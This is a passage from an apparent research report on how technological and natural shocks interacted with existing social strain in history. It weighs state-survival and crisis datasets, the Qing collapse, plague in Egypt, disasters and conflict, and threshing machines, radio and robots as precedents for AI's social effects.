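MOROS has the narrower purpose of recording how long states lasted. Luke Kemp, who studies global catastrophic risk, did most of the work. In Kemp (2024), *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, he explains that he and a research assistant combined older surveys of empires, an encyclopedia of empires, a database on modern wars, and Seshat. They removed duplicates, added 22 states from other sources, and left out 30 societies that might not have been states or whose dates were too uncertain, including the Maya and the Papal States. The full database covers more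 than 440 states from 3100 BC to 2021.

In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes, Kemp and colleagues analyzed the 324 premodern states in MOROS using survival analysis, a method also used to study deaths in living things and failures in machines. For each age, they calculated what share of the states that had lasted at least that long ended soon afterwards. This risk rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries of a state's life and then leveled off.

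In an earlier study, Samuel Arbesman examined 42 empires from between 3000 BC and AD 600 and concluded instead that their risk of ending did not change with age, so an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200.

| Chance of lasting another 50 years (invented figures) | State aged 20 | State aged 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk of 0.5% a year | 78% | 78% |
| Risk that rises from 0.2% to 1% a year over 200 years, then stays level | 83% | 61% |

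If Arbesman was right, states end through bad luck that can strike at any age, and there is no reason to look for weaknesses that build up. Scheffer and colleagues' results suggest instead that something makes older states easier to bring down. Their sample is nearly eight times as large as Arbesman's and includes the 12 centuries after AD 600 that his left out. With only 42 empires, Arbesman could easily have missed a real increase in risk with age. He also studied only empires, and a state usually needs time to become one, so his sample may have missed many states that failed while young and small.

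Other data give the finding some support. Resilience reports that an analysis of 291 societies in Seshat showed the same pattern. Washington State University, where one of the researchers works, reports that the pattern also appeared separately in Europe, the early Americas and China. But Kemp used Seshat as one of his sources for MOROS, so the agreement between the two databases is weaker evidence than it seems.

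Part of the increase in risk could come from how Kemp selected states. The database includes only states whose institutions could work without relying on one ruler's charisma, which excludes some that fell apart when their founder died. Leaving these out makes young states look safer than they were. This could explain a low risk in the first few decades, but it seems unlikely to explain a rise that continues for two centuries.

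The leveling off is harder to interpret. If fragile states tend to end early, most of those that last 300 years will be unusually sturdy. The average risk could then level off even if every state kept getting weaker. But losing the weakest states lowers the average risk, so it can't explain the earlier rise.

The biggest difficulty is deciding what counts as an end. Kemp warns that some of the states in MOROS suffered a full collapse of their political, economic and social institutions, but others only changed their form of government, as Rome did when the Republic became the Empire. In China, many of the endings were changes of dynasty after a coup or a rebellion. Washington State University notes that no Chinese dynasty of the past two millennia lasted much beyond 300 years, but China itself did not collapse each time. Some of the rising risk may therefore be a risk to ruling families and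 not to the societies they ruled. Kemp thinks separating true collapses from changes of ruler is one of the most useful improvements researchers could make.

Scheffer and colleagues list several things that might weaken states over two centuries, including environmental damage, growing complexity, rising inequality, and institutions that enrich a few people at the expense of the rest. Their analysis uses only dates, so it can't distinguish between these possible causes. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist and co-author, comes closest to the amplifier claim in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, where he says that droughts and catastrophes are often "just triggers that are effective, or not, depending on the internal dynamics" of a society. The finding fits this view, but to establish it researchers would have to show that droughts of the same size brought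 down old states more often than young ones, and MOROS contains no information on droughts.

### Missing calm periods, places and modern states

To test the amplifier claim, researchers also need to know how often strained societies avoid a crisis, and CrisisDB does not contain this information. A kingdom that had falling wages, frustrated nobles and an empty treasury for 40 years without a crisis probably never became one of the 250 candidates. The near misses and the four cases in which reform prevented the worst outcomes don't fill this gap, because each showed enough trouble to attract a historian's attention.

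A sample of crises can also distort the relationship between pressures and shocks. A society under little internal pressure needs a severe shock to push it into crisis, while a mild shock might be enough for a deeply divided society. In a database of crises, more severe shocks will therefore tend to appear alongside lower pressure, even if the two are unrelated in the world at large. Someone who looked only at crises might conclude that pressure and shocks are alternative causes when in fact they work together.

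A simple but laborious remedy would be to choose periods at random from the histories of many societies, measure the pressures and shocks in each, and only then check whether a crisis followed. MOROS comes closer to this because it includes the years in which a state survived, but it has no measures of pressure.

The coverage is uneven too. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos cite Seshat's own researchers, who say that its societies tend to be larger and more politically complex than those in comparable databases. Of the works with an identifiable region that Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos reviewed, two thirds compared societies across the globe or several continents, and none focused on Southeast Asia or Oceania. The few studies that focused on Africa or South Asia did not use Seshat. A pattern found in such data may hold for large farming empires but not for smaller or less centralized societies.

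For a question about AI, the absence of modern states matters most. CrisisDB stops in the early 20th century, and the survival analysis stops around 1800. Almost none of the states in either had universal suffrage, a modern welfare system or large numbers of university graduates. Marten Scheffer, quoted by the University of Exeter, argues that modern societies can't expect to be immune to mechanisms that operated for millennia, such as perceived unfairness and scarcity. That is plausible, but it is an argument by analogy. Seshat's *Exploring Polycrises*, a page on the project's next phase, lists among its subjects for study the effect of telecommunications and information technology on how crises arise and unfold. Until that work is done, the database offers no direct evidence on whether such technology makes crises more likely.

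### A retraction over missing data

Missing information has already led Seshat researchers to a wrong conclusion in a prominent paper. In 2019, several of the databank's founders and their co-authors reported in *Nature* that complex societies appeared before moralizing gods, who punish people for behaving badly. Some scholars think the order was the reverse, and that belief in such gods helped small societies grow into large ones by helping strangers trust each other.

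Bret Beheim and colleagues then examined the underlying data. As Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos recount, most of the relevant data points were missing, and the original team had treated each gap as evidence that a society had no moralizing gods. That assumption is risky because a small early society may leave no trace of its beliefs, whatever they were. When Beheim's group used only the observed data, or filled the gaps with a standard statistical method, the result reversed. The original paper was retracted in 2021.

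The error came from one decision about blank entries, not from the theory or the mathematics, and CrisisDB has many blanks. Its coders record "unknown" separately from "absent", so other people can check how treating the unknowns differently changes the results. But the distinction is easy to lose in a summary. In the 2023 article by Hoyer and colleagues, the mildest group on the severity chart consists of cases where the listed outcomes did not happen "or are not attested in the available sources". A society that got through its crisis peacefully and one that left hardly any records could both end up in that group.

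### How often researchers have tested the theory

Databases help test a theory only if researchers use them to look for cases where it fails. In a November 2026 review, Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos found that this has been rare. They searched four bibliographic databases and every issue of the journal *Cliodynamics*, named after the field Turchin founded to study history with mathematical models. Of the 967 records they identified, 127 met their criteria, and 35 of these were mainly about structural-demographic theory.

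| Type of work on structural-demographic theory | Number |
|---|---|
| Applies the theory to cases | 16 |
| Theoretical or secondary | 11 |
| Computational or methodological | 4 |
| Formalizes the theory | 2 |
| Sets out to test the theory | 2 |

The two tests are Georgescu's study of industrialized societies and Turchin and Korotayev's assessment of the 2010 forecast. Georgescu found serious problems, and Turchin, the theory's best-known advocate, judged his own prediction a success. In most of the 16 applications, the researchers report that the theory fits but do not say what a poor fit would have looked like or which other explanations they considered. Adding more countries in this way shows that the theory is easy to apply but does not show that it is right.

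The field is also small. Turchin is an author of 44 of the 127 works, and 19 of the 35 works on structural-demographic theory appeared in *Cliodynamics*. This is normal for a young field with an active founder, but it means fewer outsiders have checked the work than its presence in major scientific journals might suggest.

The count of two is somewhat harsh. It depends on how the reviewers classified each work, and they mention others that found limits without setting out to test the whole theory, such as the Polish study that questioned how Turchin calculates elites. Researchers in the field have also rejected some of their own ideas. Turchin and Daniel Kondor, in a study the review classifies as mathematical modeling, tested whether exhausted soil could explain why early farming populations boomed and then crashed, and concluded that it could not.

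## How epidemics, disasters and wars struck societies already under strain

The databases can't show whether a shock does more damage in a strained society than in a calm one. Historians can instead follow one society through a series of shocks as its internal condition changes, or compare societies that suffered the same shock. For recent decades, they can also use statistics on disasters and wars in most countries.

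### Qing China, 1644 to 1911

The Qing, China's last imperial dynasty, got through droughts, wars and revolts fairly well for its first 150 years. It then faced some of the deadliest rebellions in history and fell in 1911. *Structural-demographic analysis of the Qing Dynasty (1644–1912) collapse in China* (Orlandi, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) tested whether structural-demographic theory could explain the change. Hardship was measured by the scarcity of farmland per person, competition among elites by the scarcity of *jinshi* degrees (the highest in the examination system) per person, and state distress by the budget deficit as a share of revenue. The three were multiplied to get the PSI.

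China's population grew from 125 million in 1700 to over 400 million in 1850, while the area of farmland hardly changed. Between 1766 and 1812, farmland per person fell from about 3,100 square meters to 1,800. Examinations were the main route to high office, but the number of posts did not keep up with the number of people who wanted them.

| Metropolitan examination | Candidates | Degrees awarded | Pass rate |
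|---|---|---|---|
| 1691 | 2,500 | 154 | 6.2% |
| 1737 | 5,000 | 321 | 6.4% |
| 1850 | 6,000 | 209 | 3.5% |
| 1890 | 6,000 | 328 | 5.5% |

Almost all the top leaders of the Taiping Rebellion (1850–64), in which more than 20 million people died, had failed the civil examinations several times.

The state's finances held up the longest, with revenue exceeding spending until about 1840. After that, the government spent more than 290 million taels of silver suppressing the Taiping and had to pay indemnities to the foreign powers that defeated it. It preferred selling degrees to raising taxes, and sold more than 315,000 of them between 1820 and 1850. The sales brought in money but worsened another pressure by adding to the number of degree holders without a post.

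Hardship and elite competition rose throughout the 18th century and peaked early in the 19th. State distress started rising around 1800 and peaked later, and the PSI as a whole peaked in the 1840s. Britain defeated China in 1842, the Taiping Rebellion began in 1850, and a second war with Britain started during the rebellion. The dynasty lasted another half century, and the pressures on land and offices had eased somewhat by the time it fell.

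To test the theory, Orlandi and colleagues counted the years of internal war in each of 28 decades. The PSI accounted for about half the variation, and a high PSI in one decade predicted more internal war in the next. Droughts, famines and foreign wars were not significantly related to internal war.

This result has some weaknesses. Two of the three parts of the index are divided by population, and neither farmland nor the number of degrees grew much. If both had stayed fixed, doubling the population would have quadrupled the index, so anything else that grew with China's population might have fit nearly as well. Unrest also causes part of the deficit, because rebellions are expensive to suppress. Predicting the next decade's wars, with the previous decade's wars included in the model, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

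More importantly, the regressions treat pressures and shocks as rival explanations. To test the amplifier claim, researchers would need to check whether droughts in high-pressure decades were followed by more war than the separate effects of drought and pressure would add up to. Twenty-eight decades of data are probably too few to settle this.

The case for amplification rests on comparing the early Qing with the late Qing. A major drought in the 1720s caused little unrest, while famines in the mid-19th century may have contributed to huge rebellions. Hoyer and colleagues describe the environmental stresses of the two periods as similar, but Orlandi and colleagues report that famines became more frequent and severe. Both can be right, because whether a drought causes a famine depends partly on how much grain the government has stored. The early Qing ran a large system of public granaries,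 but in 1792 the emperor found that officials in one province had grossly exaggerated their reserves and had nothing to send to the hungry. With less grain in storage, a similar drought was more likely to cause a famine.

The comparison is less convincing for foreign wars. Most early campaigns succeeded and most later ones failed, but the later opponents included the British navy. China had weakened while its enemies grew stronger, and the record doesn't show how much each change contributed to the later defeats.

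### The Black Death in Egypt and England

Plague reached Egypt and Europe in 1347. Borsch, in *The Black Death in Egypt and England*, argues that Egypt and England had roughly equal economies before the plague and that their systems of landholding explain most of what happened afterwards. England's landholders were local and rural, and the country had recovered by 1500. Egypt's landholders were a military elite living in the cities, and its economy went into a long decline.

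*Plague Depopulation and Irrigation Decay in Medieval Egypt* (Borsch, 2014) explains how this happened. Egyptian farming depended on the yearly flood of the Nile. Canals carried the water into large basins, where dikes held it for about 45 days while it soaked into the soil. Every spring, workers had to dredge the canals and rebuild the dikes. Fifteenth-century writers put the workforce for the main regional network at 120,000 men, close to the figures for the same work in the 19th century.

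The plague killed many of these workers and kept returning, with about 28 outbreaks between 1349 and 1517. Landholders responded by raising rents, forcing peasants to work without wages, and keeping taxes meant for irrigation, when they could have paid the survivors more. Canals filled with silt and dikes leaked. By the early 15th century, a flood so high that it would once have drowned the fields could leave many of them dry. Borsch estimates that farm output fell to half its 1315 level by 1400, and to 42% by 1517.

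Output fell partly because so many people died. Borsch considers it realistic that rural Egypt lost more than 40% of its population over the period. If it lost 40%, a 58% fall in output means output per person fell by about 30%. Living standards may have held up better than this suggests. Pamuk and Shatzmiller, in *Plagues, Wages, and Economic Change in the Islamic Middle East, 700–1500*, found that plague and slow population recovery kept unskilled wages in Egypt and Iraq above subsistence for most of the medieval era.

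The contrast supports the idea that a shock's effects depend on the society it hits, but not the idea that they depend on visible strain. Egypt's economy was at its peak in 1315. It depended on a huge yearly effort by workers whom the elite could exploit, a weakness that did no obvious harm until the workers became scarce. An index of hardship, elite competition and debt might not have shown this weakness.

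The shock also differed somewhat between Egypt and England. In Egypt, most people lived along the river or on canals, which helped rats and fleas spread the disease, and the yearly flood drove rats into the villages. The two countries differed in geography, farming and landlords, and comparing only two countries cannot show how much each difference contributed.

### Droughts and cold periods with different outcomes

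Hoyer and colleagues also compare England and France, which faced similar environmental stress. Their comparison suggests that climate alone does not explain political turmoil. Both countries had turmoil in the 1640s and 1650s, during the cold of the 17th century. But France had its series of revolutions between 1789 and 1870, when the climate was better, and England avoided revolution in those years.

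The population of Monte Albán, a hilltop city in southern Mexico, declined in the ninth century AD. Hoyer and colleagues think many residents left to escape growing inequality, and that drought may have contributed. Elite houses in the city had become larger relative to ordinary ones. Scholars have often blamed drought for the decline, but other towns in the same valley grew at that time, including some in its driest parts.

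The Ottoman Empire is harder to fit into this account. In the 1590s it suffered its worst drought in six centuries, during a long period of rebellions led by local elites competing for too few positions. Parts of the empire lost half their population or more, but the state survived. The theory would predict a worse outcome. Hoyer and colleagues credit the empire's water systems and its distribution of supplies to people in need, and they argue that the state must have been fairly strong because it suppressed the rebellions. This argument is close to circular because it uses the empire's survival as evidence of the strength that is supposed to explain it. A fair test would measure a state's strength before the shock.

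### Disasters and armed conflict since 1980

Modern data come closer to that standard because researchers can classify countries without looking at how they responded to a particular disaster. In 2016 Carl-Friedrich Schleussner and colleagues compared the dates of armed conflicts over about 30 years with those of climate-related disasters. They used damage data from the insurer Munich Re, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Climate disasters increase risk of armed conflict in multi-ethnic countries*. Carbon Brief's *Climate-related disasters raise conflict risk, study says* reports that about 9% of the conflicts coincided with an extreme climatological event, such as a heat wave, in the same month. In the 50 most ethnically divided countries, about 23% coincided with a climate-related disaster of any kind.

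When the researchers looked at all types of disaster together, they found a link to conflict only after they took ethnic division into account. This finding is more relevant than the difference between 9% and 23%, which doesn't measure the effect of ethnic division. The 23% figure covers more types of disaster, so it would be higher even if division had no effect.

Disasters and conflicts can overlap by chance. If a country has a disaster in two months of every year, about 17% of its conflicts will start in a disaster month even if the two are unrelated. Researchers therefore have to compare the observed overlap with the overlap expected by chance. Even then, a clear link in one group of countries and no clear link in another doesn't show that the groups differ.

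| Invented figures | Conflicts | Overlap expected by chance | Observed overlap | Probability of at least this much overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided countries | 100 | 15 | 23 | About 2% |
| Other countries | 100 | 15 | 19 | About 16% |

By the usual 5% standard, disasters are linked to conflict only in the ethnically divided countries. But if disasters had the same effect in both groups, a gap of four or more conflicts between them would still appear about half the time. To show that ethnic division changes the effect of disasters, researchers have to test the difference between the groups and allow for the number of country characteristics they tried. Schleussner's team also looked at poverty, inequality and past conflict, and ethnic division stood out.

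Four years later, Schleussner worked on a follow-up that used more methods, *Multi-method evidence for when and how climate-related disasters contribute to armed conflict* (Ide, Brzoska and colleagues, 2020). The researchers found that disasters raise the risk of conflict in countries that combine a large population, the exclusion of ethnic groups from power, and low development, but not in general. The study covered 1980 to 2016 and all countries with enough data (Stockholm Resilience Centre, *Risk for armed conflict increases immediately after climate-related disasters*, 2020). The researchers checked whether disasters and conflicts coincided in time, looked for combinations of conditions that went along with conflict, and used case studies to trace what happened. They concluded that disasters mostly act by creating opportunities for armed groups, for example when a government is too busy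 with the emergency to fight them.

This is the best evidence here for an interaction between shocks and existing conditions, because similar events had different effects depending on those conditions, and the case studies suggest how. The population condition needs some caution, since large countries have more disasters and more conflicts, so the two coincide more often by chance. Poor and excluded communities also tend to suffer more damage from the same storm, so a data set based on damage may record a larger shock where it should record greater vulnerability.

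Disasters can also reduce fighting. According to *The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk*, a review of this research, fighting tends to die down in the short term when a disaster hurts the groups doing the fighting, and to escalate when it weakens the state or helps the rebels. *Bridging Research and Policy on Climate Change and Conflict* describes the effects of weather as generally small and tending to reinforce existing conditions, so a disaster can also speed up a peace process already under way. If so, shocks amplify a society's strengths as well as its weaknesses.

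### Populations that recovered better after repeated shocks

All of this might suggest that each shock leaves a society weaker for the next one. The largest study of the question found the reverse. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, examined 154 population downturns in 16 regions over 30,000 years. They used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a rough guide to how many people lived there, and gave each downturn two scores:

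resistance = 1 − 2(b − x)/(b + (b − x))

resilience = 2(b − x)/((b − x) + |b − e|) − 1

Here b is the level of activity at the start of the downturn, x is the lowest level, and e is the level at the end. If activity falls from 100 to 60 and returns to 90, resistance is 0.43 and resilience is 0.60. A full recovery would give a resilience of 1.

Populations with more frequent downturns scored higher on both resistance and resilience. The frequency of downturns accounted for 46% of the variance in resistance and 29% in resilience. Farmers and herders had downturns more often than most other groups, but they also withstood them better. Riris and colleagues suggest that people who survive hard times may learn useful practices and become more likely to build infrastructure and share knowledge.

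Their measure of frequency may have produced part of this result. For each downturn, they divided the number of downturns the region had experienced so far by the length of that downturn. A region's third downturn scores 60 per thousand years if it lasts 50 years, but only 10 if it lasts 300, even with the same earlier history. Shorter downturns therefore get higher frequency scores, and they may also be shallower and easier to recover from. A measure that doesn't depend on the downturn's length, such as the number of droughts in the previous thousand years, would avoid this problem.

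The timescale also limits what the study can show about political crises, because the median downturn lasted 98 years. A population could score well even if its government had fallen twice and many people had died, as long as its numbers had recovered a few generations later. Egypt shows that repeated shocks can do harm within a shorter period. Each failure of its irrigation system made the next repair more expensive, and new outbreaks of plague came before the workforce had recovered.

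### How AI differs from a plague or a drought

Like these shocks, AI reaches many countries at about the same time, so their institutions will account for much of the difference in results. The Egyptian case is relevant because the elite's response did much of the damage. The plague made workers scarce, which should have strengthened their bargaining position, but landlords used their power to prevent this. If AI replaces workers, it will weaken their bargaining position from the start.

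AI also differs in speed. China's population took 150 years to more than triple, and its examination system still did not adapt. AI is spreading within years, so schools, tax systems and labor laws have much less time to change. An epidemic is faster and can fill a city's graveyards in a few months, but it eventually subsides. AI keeps improving, so people may not get the quiet period that survivors of earlier downturns had to recover and apply what they had learned.

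Unlike a drought, AI brings large benefits. It can raise output, and governments can tax the increase to reduce debt or help people who lose their jobs. If AI relieves an existing weakness, the combined effect of the two could be smaller than the sum of their separate effects. The studies of disasters cannot show how likely this is, because the shocks they examine mostly destroy things.

People choose whether to adopt AI. They can slow it down, keep it out of some uses, or reverse a bad decision, although a company or country that fears falling behind its rivals may feel it has little choice. This makes AI easier to control than the weather but harder to study. Droughts arrive whether or not a government is in trouble, so researchers can compare how strained and calm countries cope with them. But a country's existing strain may affect whether it adopts AI. If indebted governments are the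 first to replace officials with AI to save money, researchers who simply compare them with other countries will blame AI for problems those governments already had. If rich and stable countries adopt it first, the same comparison will make AI look safer than it is.

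## What earlier technologies did in societies under strain

Earlier technologies are closer precedents for AI than droughts are, because people also chose to adopt them and gained from them. That choice makes their effects hard to study, since a farmer who expects a riot may not buy a machine. The best studies therefore use differences in exposure that people did not choose.

| Shock | Existing weakness | Outcome | Severity |
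|---|---|---|---|
| Threshing machines in England, 1800–1830 | Lost common land, few other jobs nearby | More than 3,000 riots | The army restored order and the state survived |
| Nazi-controlled radio in Germany, from 1933 | Old local anti-Semitism | Votes, new party members, denunciations of Jews | Extreme, but radio's share of the blame is unknown |
| Industrial robots in Western Europe, 1999–2015 | Fear of losing status, hostility to immigrants, weak unions | More votes for the radical right | Elections went on as normal |

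### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Threshing loosens grain from its husks. English farm laborers did it by hand in winter, when there was little other work, and earned up to half of their winter income from it. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. It dates from 1786 but spread slowly until prices fell after 1810.

In August 1830 riots broke out in Kent and spread to 45 counties. Crowds burned farm buildings, attacked officials and broke machines, and some people sent threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". Possible triggers included a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. Laborers were also under an older structural pressure. Many used to keep a cow or a few sheep on common land, but landowners had been enclosing it, which left these laborers dependent on wages.

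In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) measured how much the machines contributed to the riots. Nobody had kept a register of the machines, so they searched 118,758 issues of regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned one, usually in a farm sale or a manufacturer's list of customers. They added machines from agricultural surveys and compared the results with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1% of parishes with at least one recorded machine and 13.6% of those with none.

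The study used differences in soil to test whether threshing machines caused unrest or merely coincided with it. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which was harder to grow on Britain's heavy clay. Parishes with more clay therefore tended to have fewer machines, for a reason outside anyone's control. These parishes were otherwise similar to the rest in poor relief, population density and earlier unrest.

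After adjusting for other differences, Caprettini and Voth found that a parish with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines than one with none, and 0.218 fewer riots. If soil affected riots only through the machines, dividing the second number by the first gives the effect of one machine:

0.218 / 0.034 ≈ 6.4 extra riots per recorded machine

A simple comparison without the soil data gives only about 0.4. Machines missing from the records probably explain much of the difference. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspaper advertisements had mentioned a machine in only 36 of these. If the records included about one machine in nine everywhere, each recorded machine represents nine real ones, and the estimated effect of each real machine falls to about 0.7 riots.

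The study makes a good case that the machines caused riots, but it does not establish how many, and 6.4 per recorded machine is probably too high. At that rate, the roughly 600 machines in the data would have caused some 3,800 riots, but only about 3,000 took place. The margin of error runs from roughly 3 to 10 riots per recorded machine, so a lower figure would still fit the data. Wheat farming may also have affected laborers in ways unrelated to the machines. The similar levels of earlier unrest are evidence against this, though weaker evidence because riots were much rarer before 1830.

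Caprettini and Voth then divided the parishes by their distance from 15 manufacturing centers. In the more distant half, each additional machine was associated with about three times as many extra riots as in the nearer half. Their explanation is that laborers near a growing town could leave for another job, while those farther away had little choice but to stay and protest. The effect of machines was also much larger where landowners had enclosed more of the land.

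These comparisons count extra riots per machine, so they show amplification on the additive scale, as the amplifier claim requires. But the soil method loses its statistical power when the sample is cut in half, so Caprettini and Voth had to use simple comparisons, whose results they call suggestive. The gap between near and distant parishes is statistically significant. The article does not report the same test for enclosure, which they could measure only for whole districts. The evidence that machines caused riots is therefore stronger than the evidence that hardship amplified the machines' effect.

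The government sent in the army, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. An earlier working paper, also titled *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. The published article does not repeat this claim.

### Radio in Germany before and after 1933

Radio's political effect in prewar Germany depended on who controlled it. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares areas with better and worse access to broadcasts. While the democratic government broadcast news favorable to itself, Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with better access. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, his party took over the broadcasts, and radio helped the Nazis in the campaign for the last competitive election that March.

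Once the Nazi dictatorship was in place, radio helped the party recruit members and encouraged ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities. This propaganda worked best in places with a long history of anti-Semitism and backfired where anti-Semitism had historically been low.

This is stronger evidence of an interaction than a difference in size would be, because a shock that increases harm in one place and reduces it in another does so whether the change is measured in percentage points or ratios. The local attitudes were also much older than radio, so the broadcasts could not have created them.

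The study does not show that radio caused the catastrophe of Nazi rule. The Nazis became the largest party in parliament in July 1932, while government broadcasts were still working against them. Comparing places with better and worse reception can show how radio changed votes and denunciations, but not whether the dictatorship would have arisen without it.

### Industrial robots and the radical right

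A worker's current job is a poor guide to how much robots have affected that worker. Someone who would once have joined a car factory may now deliver parcels, and would look unaffected because robots don't do that job. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, instead estimated which jobs people would probably have had before robots spread, based on traits such as age, gender and education, and on the jobs that used to exist in each person's region. They combined these estimates with how easily a machine could do each job and how fast the country was installing robots.

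In their data on 13 Western European countries, people with more exposure were more likely to vote for the radical right. Bocconi University, where all three worked, reports a gap of 3.5 percentage points between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure. That is large, because these parties averaged only about 5% support in the sample. People with more exposure were also less likely to have a permanent contract, and they were less satisfied with their government and with democracy.

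*We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), an earlier version of the study, suggests that existing weaknesses help explain why workers who lose out to machines turn to the right, even though left-wing parties promise to compensate them. Governments were short of money, especially after the financial crisis, so these promises had become less believable. Labor unions, which had long tied factory workers to the left, were also in decline. Stanig told Dolan (2022), in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, that the team suspected the unions' decline mattered and was collecting data to test this.

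The evidence that local conditions changed the effect of robots is weaker than it first appears. Bocconi University reports that the gap between the most and least exposed people was a little over three points in Lombardy in 2006 and up to 6.5 points in the North region of France in 2002. Exposure was more unequal in the French region, so the same effect per unit of exposure would produce a wider gap there without any amplification.

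The 2021 article reports significant interplay between automation and other causes of radical-right voting, such as nativism (hostility to immigrants) and a sense of threatened status. But Stanig says that exposure to automation tends to make people more nativist and more worried about their status. If so, these attitudes are partly a result of automation, not a weakness that existed before it. PoliSciData's *Globalization and Automation Fuel Rise of Right-Wing Populism in Europe* summarizes another study, of 15 countries, which found that the financial crisis strengthened the link between automation and support for the extreme right. This finding comes closer to supporting the amplifier claim, but the crisis hit most of these countries at once, and much else that could have changed how people voted happened at the same time.

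No direct replication of the robot study appears to exist, but related work supports its main finding. *The populist backlash against globalization* (Scheiring, Serrano-Alarcón and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 studies of whether economic insecurity causes populism. All 36 reported a significant effect, and a common estimate was that insecurity explained about a third of recent surges in populism. Such uniform results can be a sign of publication bias, where studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. Scheiring and colleagues did find this bias, but the link remained after they corrected for it.

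Other research questions whether hardship is the cause. Thomas Kurer followed workers in routine jobs in Britain, Germany and Switzerland. *The declining middle*, a summary by the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), reports his conclusion that these workers backed the populist right to protect their social status, not because they had become poorer. People who actually lose their jobs are more likely to stop voting, according to IFOW's *Automation, digitalisation and artificial intelligence in the workplace*. Election results may therefore be poor evidence about the people a technology has hurt most.

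The radical right has also grown greatly since 2015, when the robot study's data end. *The Electoral Coalition of the Radical Right in Western Europe* lists vote shares of 20.8% for Alternative for Germany in 2025, double its result four years earlier, and 28.85% for Austria's Freedom Party in 2024. The older data can't show whether exposure to robots still adds about 3.5 points or now adds more.

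### How much support this gives the amplifier claim

Local conditions seem to have mattered in all three cases, though the German evidence for this is the most convincing and the evidence on robots is the least. The conditions that mattered were not always the ones structural-demographic theory would predict. Enclosure fits the theory's idea of popular hardship, but old anti-Semitism is not part of the Political Stress Index, and none of the studies measured whether competition among elites changed the technology's effect.

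Most of the outcomes were riots and votes, and these may overstate the effects of a typical technology. Scholars study the Swing riots partly because they were the largest wave of unrest in English history. Caprettini and Voth acknowledge that unrest caused by technological unemployment has been rare. Some social effects are also too slow and private to show up as unrest. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites research that associates robots in the United States with fewer marriages and more divorces.

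These studies also compare parishes, towns or individuals within a country, while the amplifier claim is about whole societies. Unrest spreads, and Caprettini and Voth found more riots in places closer to Elham, the village where the first one happened. If machines in one parish led to riots in the next, comparing the two would understate the harm. Robots may also have made a whole country richer and calmer, a benefit we would miss by comparing its more and less exposed citizens.

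### From farm and factory work to professional work

Caprettini and Voth argue that threshing machines caused more trouble than later technologies partly because the machines took away the main winter income of farm laborers, the largest group of workers in most English counties. Computers replaced telephone operators and secretaries more gradually, and those workers were a small part of the labor force. Computers also created skilled jobs, while horses, women and boys could run a threshing machine. Even automation's large effect on American wages built up over several decades.

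AI could resemble the threshing machine more than the computer in these respects. It can do many kinds of office work, including some of the skilled jobs that computers created. Skilled workers have lost work to machines before. Anelli and colleagues note that 19th-century factories let unskilled workers make goods that had once required trained artisans. But each of those machines did a particular kind of work, and AI is much more general.

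Nearby industry gave English laborers some protection from the threshing machine, because they could move to a factory town and do work the machine could not. AI could weaken this kind of protection because it is more general. An accountant whom AI has replaced may find that it is also reducing the demand for analysts, translators and programmers. But many professionals have savings, and many live in large cities with a wide range of employers, so their losses may be less concentrated than those of a farming village. The comparison depends more on how many professionals will need to change occupation at the same time than on how many tasks AI can do.

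Knotz (2025), in *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated*, provides some evidence on how professionals react politically to the threat of automation. The study used a survey of 23,420 people in 27 countries, conducted in October and November 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. About a third of graduates already thought that a robot, software or AI was likely to replace their job within five years, about the same share as non-graduates. Graduates who thought so were about three percentage points more likely to support the populist right.

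Knotz found no significant effect among people without a degree, which seems inconsistent with the robot study. But the two studies measured different things, since people can be exposed to robots without knowing it or worry about them without being exposed. Knotz also found a clear effect among people with the least education and relatively high incomes, which fits the idea that people react to the prospect of losing what they have. Because the survey questioned each person only once, it can't rule out that people drawn to the populist right are more pessimistic about their jobs to begin with. The shift in voting intentions was also small, at three points.

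Unlike threshing machines and industrial robots, AI is also a means of communication. It could threaten people's jobs while also supplying messages about whom to blame, and none of these studies examined a technology that did both. The German case suggests that the effect of such messages would depend heavily on who controls the AI systems and what the audience already believes.

Colantone is fairly optimistic about automation because firms that adopt robots tend to be successful, so governments can tax their gains to help people who lose out. But the study that PoliSciData summarizes found that welfare compensation appeared ineffective. If Kurer is right about status, that would help explain the finding, because benefit payments can replace lost wages but not lost social position.

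## Jobs, blocked careers and political unrest

The threshing machine hurt people with little money, schooling or influence, but AI may hurt people with more of all three. In *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, Turchin argues that this makes AI more dangerous than earlier technologies. He is right only if AI blocks the careers of many educated people and enough of them turn against the political system. Economists have studied AI's effect on careers intensively since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but there is much less research on whether blocked careers cause unrest.

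### Turchin's argument about AI and the elite

Turchin thinks social power determines who loses from a new technology and how much trouble follows. His extreme case is the horse. Between 1900 and 1960, the number of horses in the United States fell from 21 million to 3 million as cars and tractors replaced them. This caused no unrest because horses have no social power.

American men without college degrees once had some power but have lost much of it. Their real wages have stagnated since the late 1970s, and more recently their life expectancy has fallen. Turchin blames technology for only part of this. He gives more weight to weaker unions and labor standards, whereas his earlier account of American wages relied largely on the supply of workers.

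Many of these men were angry, but in Turchin's view ordinary people need counter-elites to organize them before they can make a revolution. Without such leaders, the men could do little more than vote for populists such as Donald Trump.

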